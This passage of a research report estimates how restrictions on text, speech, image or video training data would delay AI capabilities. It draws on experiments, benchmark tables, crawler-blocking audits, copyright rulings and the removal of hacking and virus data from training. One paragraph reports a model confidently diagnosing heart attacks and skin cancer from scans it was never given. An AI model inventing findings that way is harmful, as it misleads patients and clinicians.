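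Even the good results are weak evidence about the effects of a text ban, because all of these generators learned from videos paired with text. They could not follow written requests without that training. Newer generators may be better at puzzles, but a developer under a strict ban could not build them in the same way.

### Estimating the delay

Suppose a developer wants to use speech to match a language model trained on 32 trillion tokens of text, the size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus. At four tokens a second, the same number of tokens would require about 2.2 billion hours of speech. If speech is as inefficient as in Meta's largest experiment, the developer would need 100 times as much, or 220 billion hours, which is about 27 hours of recordings from every person alive.

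Apple had tens of millions of hours of recordings. If the developer has 50 million hours and trains on them ten times, Cuervo and Marxer's formula for repeated speech makes them equivalent to about 430 million hours of fresh recordings. The developer would still need about 520 times as much. In the earlier estimates for lost text, the data needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 1.7 each year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 12 years, or just under six if progress is twice as fast. A developer with ten times as many recordings would get there about four years sooner at the slower rate.

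This calculation extends the results far beyond the scale of the experiments, and some of its assumptions make the estimated delay too short. GSLM2 improves more slowly than text models as data increases, so the penalty would probably exceed 100 at the scale of DeepSeek-V4. People also rarely read computer programs or long proofs aloud, and no amount of conversation would replace them. A developer might use reinforcement learning to teach programming, but only if the ban allowed a model to train on programs it had written.

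However, the assumed rate of progress is for methods that thousands of researchers have worked on for years, and speech-only training has had far less attention. Meta reduced the data penalty from about 10,000 to 100 in less than two years, which would have taken more than eight years at the assumed rate. A text ban would give every large developer a reason to look for more such improvements. The delay therefore seems more likely to be several years than several decades, though programming and mathematics could take longer than conversation.

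The most useful advance would be a way to learn as much from an hour of speech as from its transcript. In the example above, this would remove the hundredfold penalty and cut the delay from 12 years to about three. The remaining delay would come from having too little speech. Children show that much more efficient learning is possible. At three words a second, GSLM2's 6 million hours contain about 65 billion words, 650 times the 100 million that the BabyLM competition allows as a human-sized amount. Children don't learn from sound alone, though, so a model may need more than recordings to do as well.

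Better speech units seem the most promising route. Meta's new units accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in how fast error fell with data, while combining several streams mostly reduced error by a constant proportion. Other researchers are trying units about as long as a syllable, which would shorten the sequences a model has to process. But when Cuervo and Marxer merged their units into longer ones, their models did worse on the language tests, and the researchers could not explain why.

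## How much deployed AI systems depend on language and on vision

AI products that handle images, video or robots depend on text at almost every stage of their training, so restricting text would set back nearly all of them, including those that seem to be mostly about pictures. Text-only models have come within a few months of the best multimodal models in mathematics and programming. A rule that allowed training only on text would mainly delay a shorter list of skills, such as operating software through its screen, guiding robots, reading medical images and judging visual designs. This evidence comes from products, so it is messier than evidence from controlled experiments, but it covers much larger models.

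### How a picture reaches a language model

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a typical vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. It uses the late-fusion design explained earlier, with a vision encoder, a projector (which Alibaba calls a merger) and a language backbone from the Qwen3 series (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen scale and asks how much the flour weighs. If the encoder uses a grid of 32 by 32 squares, it produces 1,024 rows of numbers. The merger combines each block of four neighboring squares into one token, and the resulting 256 tokens enter the backbone along with the question. Qwen3-VL also adds rows from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the backbone's first three layers, which makes it less likely to lose fine details such as the marks on the dial. The backbone then generates the answer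 one token at a time. For video, the system inserts the time as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.

Almost all the parameters are in the backbone. Qwen3-VL's usual encoder has about 400 million parameters, while the largest version of the whole model has 235 billion. The encoder in Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in 7,000, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. These ratios somewhat understate how much of each model is used for vision, because the backbone also processes the visual tokens.

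Even the vision encoder usually learns from text. Qwen3-VL's encoder is a version of SigLIP 2, which learned from 40 billion pairs of images and text, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Moonshot instead trained Kimi K3's encoder from random parameters, together with the language model, through next-token prediction, according to Hugging Face's *MoonViT V2* page. This removes the separate pretraining on captions, but the encoder still improves only when its output helps the model predict the next token.

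Much of the text in visual training data now comes from other models. Alibaba used an earlier vision-language model to rewrite image captions in more detail, using the text that originally accompanied each image. It also used models, with no human annotation, to label 30 million images for training in reading text. A text restriction that covered captions and model output would remove most of the text that explains Alibaba's training images, even if it left the images themselves available.

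Developers often add sound in a similar way. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers added vision first and audio last. In the audio stage, they trained only a small adapter between the audio encoder and the language backbone, and only on speech recognition tasks. The model therefore learned to connect sound to the rest of its processing entirely by matching recordings to written words.

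### Language in image generators and robots

Image generators also use language, mainly to control what they produce. In Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, a text encoder turns the user's request into numbers. The image network removes noise in steps, using these numbers at each step to match the picture to the request. The encoder was trained on captioned images.

Training on better captions makes image generators follow requests more closely. OpenAI reported in 2023 that 95% of the captions it used to train DALL·E 3 were machine-written. Without any text, developers could still train a network to produce realistic pictures. Users could steer it with sketches or sample images, but not by describing what they wanted.

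Many robot models start from a vision-language model. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, is a vision-language model trained to produce a robot's movements as short strings of tokens, the same way it produces words. OpenVLA, from 2024, has a 7-billion-parameter language backbone and was trained on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Starting from a vision-language model gives the robot a large vocabulary of objects and instructions that would be very expensive to teach through demonstrations alone.

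But a robot with a language backbone may not make much use of language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies of this problem and finds that models that answer questions about pictures tend to make too little use of the picture, while models that control robots tend to make too little use of the instruction. Meta's V-JEPA 2, described earlier, can plan simple movements after learning from video without captions. Restricting text would therefore probably delay robots that take varied requests much more than machines that repeat one task.

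### What text teaches a model about pictures

If language models learn useful knowledge about the visual world from text, restricting text would weaken the vision systems built on them, even if developers kept every image. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn such knowledge. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments at Meta, which took 500,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip).

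In a typical experiment, the researchers trained language models with 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of text, varying only the kind of text. They then attached the same vision encoder to each model and trained them all on the same million captioned pictures, followed by the same 3.5 million instructions and answers, about 2 million of which included a picture. Any difference between the models on the 16 visual tests therefore had to come from the text.

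Training on code, mathematics and academic writing was among the best preparation for counting objects, judging spatial relations and solving visual puzzles. Writing about art and food also helped. Visual scores rose with the share of reasoning material until it made up about three quarters of the text. A small amount of text describing how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, scored 32.7 on average, two points more than the worst mixture in the same search.

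Scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose in nearly the same way with each of the three encoders the team tried, two of which had learned from images without captions. Basic perception varied with the encoder, and it fell most when the researchers removed the image exercises for practicing perception. A model seems to learn from text how to reason about what is in a picture, but to depend more on training with images to recognize what is there.

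An experiment in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The developers initialized one vision encoder with a text model's parameters and another with random parameters, then trained both identically. The first encoder was much better at reading text in images. The randomly initialized encoder did better on half of the 16 visual tests, and led by 9.5 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

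Han and colleagues also asked their models to explain their answers. As the share of code reasoning in the text rose from 0% to 100%, the explanations became six times as long, and the proportion that another model judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. More than 90% were still judged unsound, so these small models had learned only a little reasoning that they could apply to pictures.

The largest test used two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens of text. One model's text was 20% code and 5% mathematics, a mixture chosen for language tests. The other's was 35% code and 10% mathematics. After the same training on images, the second model scored 38.6 on the visual tests and the first scored 37.3. The second was also slightly better at language. Every experiment used a single random starting point, so chance may explain some of the 1.3-point difference.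 The study covered only still images and only models with an attached encoder.

### Visual tests that models pass without the picture

Some of the apparent visual skill of current products comes from guessing. *MMGist* (2026) gave models the questions from popular visual tests without the images. The models answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge.

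In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did the same with three tests of video understanding. They gave the models only the question and the possible answers, with no video or subtitles.

| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
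| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Common sense is often enough to answer a question about a video without watching it. For example, one question asks what a person climbing down a cliff relies on for support, and the answer is a rope. Zhang and colleagues found that newer and larger models improved mostly on questions they could answer without the video, while the benefit of seeing the video often stayed the same or shrank.

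The researchers found the same weakness in training data. GPT-5-mini could answer about 31% of a large set of visual training questions without any visual input. When the researchers removed those questions and trained a model on the rest, it scored up to 6.2 points higher than a model trained on the full set. Some of the data that developers count as visual training evidently teaches models very little about vision.

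Every model in the table had trained on images, so some of the knowledge behind its guesses may have come from pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a test that avoids this problem. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could not read an X-ray, but it had learned patterns in how people wrote the questions.

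In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points on some 3D reasoning tasks but hardly changed them on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Google's Gemma4-31B scored 100% with no image.

A company under a text-only rule could therefore get respectable scores on many visual tests with a model that had never processed an image. To measure how much the rule had delayed visual skills, researchers would need tests that models fail without the images.

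### Comparing text-only and multimodal models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence on whether vision makes a model better at other things, listing exam results with and without vision. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam either way. With vision, it scored higher on the law school admission test (163 against 161) and the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school (163 against 157 out of 170), but lower on a chemistry olympiad exam (36 against 38 out of 60). Some of the exams included diagrams, so part of the gain probably came from seeing them. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, and the scores cannot show whether learning from images had improved GPT-4's reasoning.

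Qwen3-VL allows a closer comparison because Alibaba published its text scores beside those of a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. The table shows results for seven of the 17 tests.

| Text test | Subject | Qwen3-VL | Text-only Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many fields | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| AIME-25 | Competition mathematics | 74.7 | 70.3 |
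| HMMT-25 | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| PolyMATH | Mathematics in many languages | 45.1 | 50.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 54.3 | 51.8 |
| BFCL-v3 | Using software tools | 67.7 | 70.9 |

The text-only model did better on 12 of the 17 tests and averaged 0.8 points higher. Alibaba's researchers write that their largest vision-language model beats its text-only counterpart on most language tests, but that is not true of this pair. Qwen3-VL's gains in competition mathematics are larger than the average difference, but it also had extra training on written mathematics and code, which could easily account for them.

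A more recent pair of models comes from DeepSeek, which in August 2026 released a version of its text-only V4 Flash that can process images. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026), the new version did better than the original on six of seven text tests. The exception was a test of finding security flaws in software. DeepSeek's own description, included in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, calls the two models' performance on text-only tasks comparable. DeepSeek had trained the new version further, so it would probably have improved somewhat even without images.

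Brown, Hoang and colleagues separated the effect of images from the effect of further training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens of text, then continued training it on either text alone or a mix of text and images, using the same amount of compute for both. The multimodal versions scored within a point of the text-only version on language tests. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but the result suggests that adding vision to a finished language model has little effect on its language ability.

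DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is probably the largest text-only model from that year with published scores against leading competitors. The table combines figures from Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* and Handy AI's *Model Drop*. All three competitors accept images.

| Text test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2026, mathematics | 95.2 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 94.7 |
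| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | 89.8 | 91.4 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 93.5 | Not listed | 88.8 | 91.7 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, factual recall | 57.9 | Not listed | Not listed | 75.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0, long computer tasks | 67.9 | 75.1 | Not listed | Not listed |

DeepSeek's model was about as good as its competitors at mathematics and programming contests, but clearly worse at recalling facts and at long tasks. The company estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders. If missing images explained that whole gap, a text-only rule would delay these skills by three to six months. Missing images probably explain much less of it, because DeepSeek also had less access to advanced chips than its American competitors. Pictures also seem unlikely to help a model recall a fact such as the year of a treaty. Still, DeepSeek may be unusually good at training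 on text, in which case its results would understate how much models lose by training without images.

Competing AI companies keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders cannot compare models that differ only in the images they were trained on. Customers want to upload photographs, scanned contracts and screenshots, so a company would add vision even if it did nothing for mathematics. The fact that nearly every leading company has added vision therefore does not show that it makes models more intelligent.

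### Mathematics, software and AI research

The skills most likely to speed up AI development depend mainly on text. The groundbreaking mathematics that Pachocki linked to OpenAI's improving pretraining consists of written arguments. To let a computer check a proof, mathematicians or an AI system write it in a formal language such as Lean, which looks much like program code. Developers can also use the result of the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, and none of these steps requires images.

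Programming also relies mainly on language. A coding agent reads files, writes changes, runs tests and reads the error messages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 80.6 on SWE-Verified, a test of repairing real software, even though it cannot process images. Most experiments in AI research also run from written commands and save their results as numbers. An AI agent can read these numbers directly, without the graphs that researchers like to use.

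A rule that allowed training only on text would therefore leave most of AI's contribution to AI research in place. It might also have little lasting effect on visual skills, if faster research led to methods that needed fewer images once the rule ended. Restricting text, including code, would instead remove the main training data for AI research work.

It is somewhat uncertain whether models need images in training to do research-level mathematics. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra's training data included images, audio and video, and it may have used similar data for the models that produced its mathematical results. A text-only model has succeeded in mathematics competitions, so images were probably not essential to OpenAI's results, but competition problems are shorter and better defined than open research questions. Some mathematicians rely heavily on diagrams, and a model might conceivably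 benefit from them too.

### Skills that need images

Operating ordinary software is probably the most valuable skill that a text-only rule would delay. Some programs and web pages provide a written list of their buttons and labels, which a text-only agent can use. Others show only a picture on a screen. In 2025, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 41 out of 100 on OSWorld, a test of tasks on a desktop computer, and 63.7 on AndroidWorld, a similar test for phones. Newer models do better. DeepSeek reported substantial gains on tasks that combine images with computer use when it added vision to V4 Flash. The new model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on only three of 11 tests, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches an experimental multimodal model to rival Anthropic*.

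Design is similar. Qwen3-VL scored 93.4 on Design2Code, a benchmark in which models write the code for a web page from a picture of it. A text-only model can write a web page from a description, but it cannot look at the result to check for problems such as a heading that covers a photograph. It could detect some of these problems by calculating from the positions in the code, but judging whether the page looks good would be much harder.

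For robots, general ability is a poor substitute for visual training. RefSpatialBench tests whether a model can point to a place in a picture from a description of where it is, as a robot must do before it puts down a cup. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives scores of 69.9 for the largest Qwen3-VL, 36.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did better than Qwen3-VL on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge with pictures. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-VL on pointing and on the relative positions of objects, which probably explains much of its lead on RefSpatialBench. A developer limited to text could not train a model this way.

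AI systems that read medical images also need to be trained on images, although the standard tests are too flawed to show how well current models do this task. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans, heart recordings and skin photographs that they never supplied. It often described a serious illness anyway, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A text-only rule would delay reliable tools for reading medical images, but developers could still build systems that work from a doctor's written notes.

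How long these delays outlasted a temporary text-only rule would depend partly on how much work it takes to add vision to an existing language model. Alibaba used about 2.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, including some plain text, to turn Qwen3 into Qwen3-VL. The model has 22 billion parameters active for each token, so by the usual formula this took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 7% of the compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. A large company could complete such a run in weeks. Robots would take longer, because developers would also have to collect recordings of movements, which are much scarcer than photographs.

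## What happened when training data was actually restricted

Since 2023, website owners, courts and some developers have withheld limited amounts of training data, but nobody has kept an entire modality from every AI developer. Losing a few percent of web text has had almost no measurable effect on general ability. Copyright claims have made some data more expensive but little of it unavailable. Removing one dangerous subject from the training data weakened models' ability in that subject, slightly for hacking and severely for biological viruses. These restrictions were much milder than a ban, so they are a better guide to the effects of a mild rule than of a strict one.

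### Websites that block AI crawlers

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites automatically and copy what they find. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask each crawler not to visit some or all of the site. Major search engines follow these requests, but the file has no legal force of its own.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured how many website owners had refused AI crawlers by April 2024. They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. These were the roughly 4,000 largest sources and a random sample of 10,000. The researchers used archived copies of each site to track monthly changes in its rules since 2016.

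In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers in the study supplied about 1% of the text. OpenAI and Google then introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block them without blocking search engines. By April 2024 the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to about a quarter within a year, with some variation between collections. The increase was largest for news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt and restricted 45% of the text in C4.

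These figures overstate what any single developer lost. The audit counted a site as restricted if it blocked at least one of the crawlers, and site owners blocked OpenAI far more often than its competitors. Of the text from C4's largest sources, 25.9% was closed to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic, 9.8% to Google and 4.1% to Meta. A block also applies only to future visits. C4 consists of pages collected in April 2019, and a developer that already had a copy could keep using all of it.

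Some companies ignored the refusals. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reports that several large companies, including the AI search company Perplexity, had used disguised crawlers to get around robots.txt. According to Longpre and colleagues, most crawlers ignore terms of service.

The blocked share was still growing in January 2025, when it reached about 8% of English web text in two Swiss projects described below. That is close to the 2024 audit's forecast of another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025.

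AI kept improving quickly after the audit ended, as reasoning models arrived and pretraining gains sped up in early 2026. This is unsurprising, because under the earlier formula, losing even half of a developer's text would cause a delay of only 11 days. Continued progress is therefore good evidence that small losses of text do little to slow AI progress, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of large losses.

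### Training without the blocked pages

A better test is to compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from the blocked pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when its pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection.

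On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the restricted collection averaged 42.8%. The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, to simulate a refusal by the whole news industry. A model trained on what remained averaged 42.6%. Differences this small are probably due to chance.

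The loss did so little harm partly because websites republish each other's material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times*. After the researchers removed every site that refused crawlers, 0.267% still did. A text restriction based on the original publisher's wishes would miss many such copies.

The reduced model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead. Excluding blocked pages also lowered scores in medicine. To test this, the researchers took a model that had learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from major medical sites that refuse crawlers. The version with those pages scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and 46.9% on facts about public health and science, while the version without them scored 61.4% and 44.5%.

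The medical pages made no clear difference when the researchers ran the same test on a model that had seen only 90 billion tokens. Short training runs may therefore understate what specialized text contributes. The tests of general knowledge used models trained on just 100 billion tokens, so their near-zero result may not hold for commercial models trained on a hundred times as much. Both models received the same number of tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular pages, not of having less text.

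*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two universities applied the same rule to a much larger model. Apertus has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. The team checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English sites and the million largest sites in other languages, then deleted blocked material from everything collected between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. The team treated sites without a robots.txt file as willing to take part.

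Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus came close to the best results on multilingual tests among models with fully public training data. In several settings it also beat models whose developers keep their data secret. They did not train a second version that included the blocked pages, so these results cannot show how much the filter hurt performance. The project does show that a developer can respect websites' refusals and still collect about half as much text as DeepSeek-V4 used.

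### Training only on openly licensed text

A rule that requires permission in advance would leave developers much less data than a rule that excludes data only when someone refuses its use. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model can be under something like the permission rule. They collected eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use and change for any purpose. The 30 sources include research papers, government documents, patents, old books, wikis, program code and transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube videos.

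The researchers excluded sources where someone other than the owner might have attached the license. They also excluded text generated by language models, because those models had been trained on unlicensed material.

They used the collection to train two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. On more than half of the tests, the first did better than models of the same size trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed text, including Meta's original Llama. The second was about as good as Llama 2, which was trained with a similar amount of computing power. Both were strong in academic knowledge and programming.

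The models were weaker on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because the collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. A license requirement would mostly remove informal text of this kind.

The shortage of text is a bigger obstacle for a developer that wants to build a leading model. The team repeated some sources up to six times to reach a trillion tokens, and up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests. Part of its lead comes from using much more compute. A company with little text could also buy that compute, but could not use it as well.

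If open licenses allow about a trillion distinct tokens, somewhat more than the first Comma model used, 32 passes over them would be worth about 14 trillion fresh tokens by the earlier formula. Developers would then need about 18 months of progress in training methods to make up the difference from DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion. The delay would be longer if the formula overstates the value of heavy repetition, as earlier experiments suggest. It would be shorter if developers found more open text. They probably would, because the Common Pile is mostly in English and researchers assembled it with far less money than a large company has.

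This estimate is for a rule that would not let developers buy permission. In practice they often can, and the courts have so far done more to decide when developers must pay than to stop them from using text.

### Court rulings about text

The largest settlement left the developer free to train on books. Authors had sued Anthropic for copying their work, and in 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to download millions of books from pirate libraries and keep them. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 another judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works.

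The settlement was expensive because of how Anthropic had obtained the books. At $30 each, new copies of all 482,000 works would have cost about $14 million, or 1% of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning them. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sher Tremonte, mentions that Anthropic did buy some books. Under this ruling, a company has to pay for books but can still train on any book it can buy.

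Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled similarly for Meta in 2025, based on the evidence the authors had presented. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he warned that AI output might flood the market for human work and that authors could win on this ground with a better-prepared case. The main cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided in November 2026.

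The first appeals court ruling on AI training, in September 2026, went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a search tool for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a license, and ROSS then trained the tool on memos based on about 25,000 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court decisions. The court found that this was not fair use, because the tool served much the same purpose as Westlaw and competed with it.

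The judges also found that the copying had harmed a growing market for licenses to train AI on headnotes. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls this finding hard to reconcile with the California decisions, because both judges there refused to count lost license fees as harm. If other courts follow the appeals court, developers will have to pay for much more of their text. But the ruling expressly distinguishes generative models from ROSS's tool, which only retrieved passages and wrote nothing.

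The restricted data in this case also had an easy substitute. According to The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court held that ROSS could have used the judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and chose the headnotes because they were easier to work with. A developer in that position can still get the legal knowledge from the opinions, though less conveniently.

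German courts have been less favorable to developers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in favor of GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, in a case about OpenAI's use of German song lyrics. OpenAI has appealed, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm*. Even if the ruling stands, a language model trained without song lyrics would lose very little of its general ability.

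### Speech, music, images and video

Owners' terms restrict some modalities more than others. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, traced the contents of almost 4,000 public datasets back to their original sources. It found that a dataset's own license was often more permissive than the terms of the websites or models its contents came from.

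| Type of data | Amount examined | Share whose own license forbids commercial use | Share with such a restriction in its sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text for later training stages | 2.1 trillion tokens | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech | 775,000 hours | 26% | 78% |
| Video | 1.13 million hours | 33% | 99% |

The figure for text is not typical of pretraining data, because the audit covered only text used after pretraining. Much of that text comes from commercial models whose terms forbid customers from using the output to build competing products. The 2024 audit found that terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of ordinary web text.

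YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video data. Its terms forbid crawling by other companies, even when the uploader has chosen an open license. They also allow Google, YouTube's owner, to use uploaded material for the website's business, which may include training AI. Strict enforcement would therefore restrict Google's competitors far more than Google.

For those competitors, enforcing every website's terms would act partly like a text-only rule. They would lose almost all public video and most public speech but keep about half of web text, which they could train on twice. If the controlled experiments are right, this would delay visual skills much more than language skills. Images might also be scarce. Kandpal and colleagues mention a collection of about 70 million openly licensed images, at most 7% of the more than one billion that Anthropic and OpenAI each declared.

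Lawsuits have changed training most in music. The American company Suno had trained its song-generating models on recordings copied from the internet. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against it in a second case brought by GEMA. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* describes how GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, without specifying any melody, and got back recognizable versions. The court concluded that the models had memorized the songs. It also applied American law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's claim of fair use, partly because users could get the songs out so easily.

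By then Suno had begun to buy licenses. It settled with Warner Music in November 2025, and by September 2026 it was training on licensed music, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* adds that Suno withdrew its older models when it released its new v6 models. This is about as close as any successful AI company has come to giving up its original training data.

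Suno may not have given it up completely, though. The company says v6 also learned from its users' creations and preferences. Sony and Universal argue in a new lawsuit that this means training on songs generated by the old models, which had learned from their recordings without permission. If so, v6 could have kept much of what the earlier models learned from the recordings, even without direct access to them. A restriction on text would have the same loophole if developers could still train on the output of older models.

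Copyright claims are also larger relative to revenue for Suno than for leading language model companies. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reports that Suno expected about $300 million in annual revenue and investors valued it at $5.4 billion. The new lawsuit covers at least 60,202 recordings, and the maximum damages of $150,000 for each would total about $9 billion, or 30 years of revenue at that rate. Courts rarely award the maximum, but the possibility gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

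Its competitor Udio has gone further, signing agreements with Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin, the publisher Kobalt and an association of American music publishers between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Sony is the only major label still suing. Such deals are possible because a few companies control most popular recordings. That concentration also lets a single owner withhold a large part of the supply, which no owner of web text can do.

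Courts have made fewer decisions about pictures and video. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an American company whose models generate images and video. In September 2026 a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the image and video data used for versions 4 to 8 of its models (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The case was still at an early stage in late November, when the judge seemed inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney had encouraged its users to infringe copyright (Clough, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*, 2026).

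In Britain, the picture agency Getty lost part of its case against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, because the court had no authority over training in another country. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that British and German judges disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Until higher courts settle such questions, developers can keep training in one country on pictures they might have to license in another.

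### Removing a dangerous subject

Developers have sometimes voluntarily removed training data that could make a model dangerous. These cases are the best evidence about narrow restrictions because the developers were trying to weaken one ability without affecting the others.

Moonshot restricted the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. The company planned to let anyone download the model, after which it could no longer control how people used it. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that material about cyberattacks had ended up in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed it from both but kept the general programming material.

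The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit flaws in software. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But The Next Web reported that its predecessor scored only 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still made about five sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. If the improvement came at a steady rate, the removal would have set hacking ability back by about a sixth of the time between the two models.

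The effect was probably small because hacking is closely related to programming. A model that can read code, understand why it fails and correct it already has most of the skills it needs to exploit the failure. Moonshot also removed the material only from later stages of training, so the model may have learned about attacks during pretraining. A stricter filter might have lowered the score further, but at some point it would also have removed material that makes the model a good programmer.

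Excluding data has had a greater effect on biological models. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 on genomes from all kinds of living things but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The institute's researchers found that the model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly. It was also little better than chance at judging how mutations would affect the proteins of viruses that infect people.

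The two cases probably turned out differently because the missing data was easier to replace in one than in the other. Programming material teaches a model much of what it needs for hacking, but the genomes of bacteria, plants and animals apparently teach it little about the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data. A narrow restriction on biological sequences could therefore delay a dangerous skill considerably without slowing general AI. The delay may not last, because people can sometimes restore the ability by training the finished model on the missing data.

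### Why a strict ban could have a larger effect

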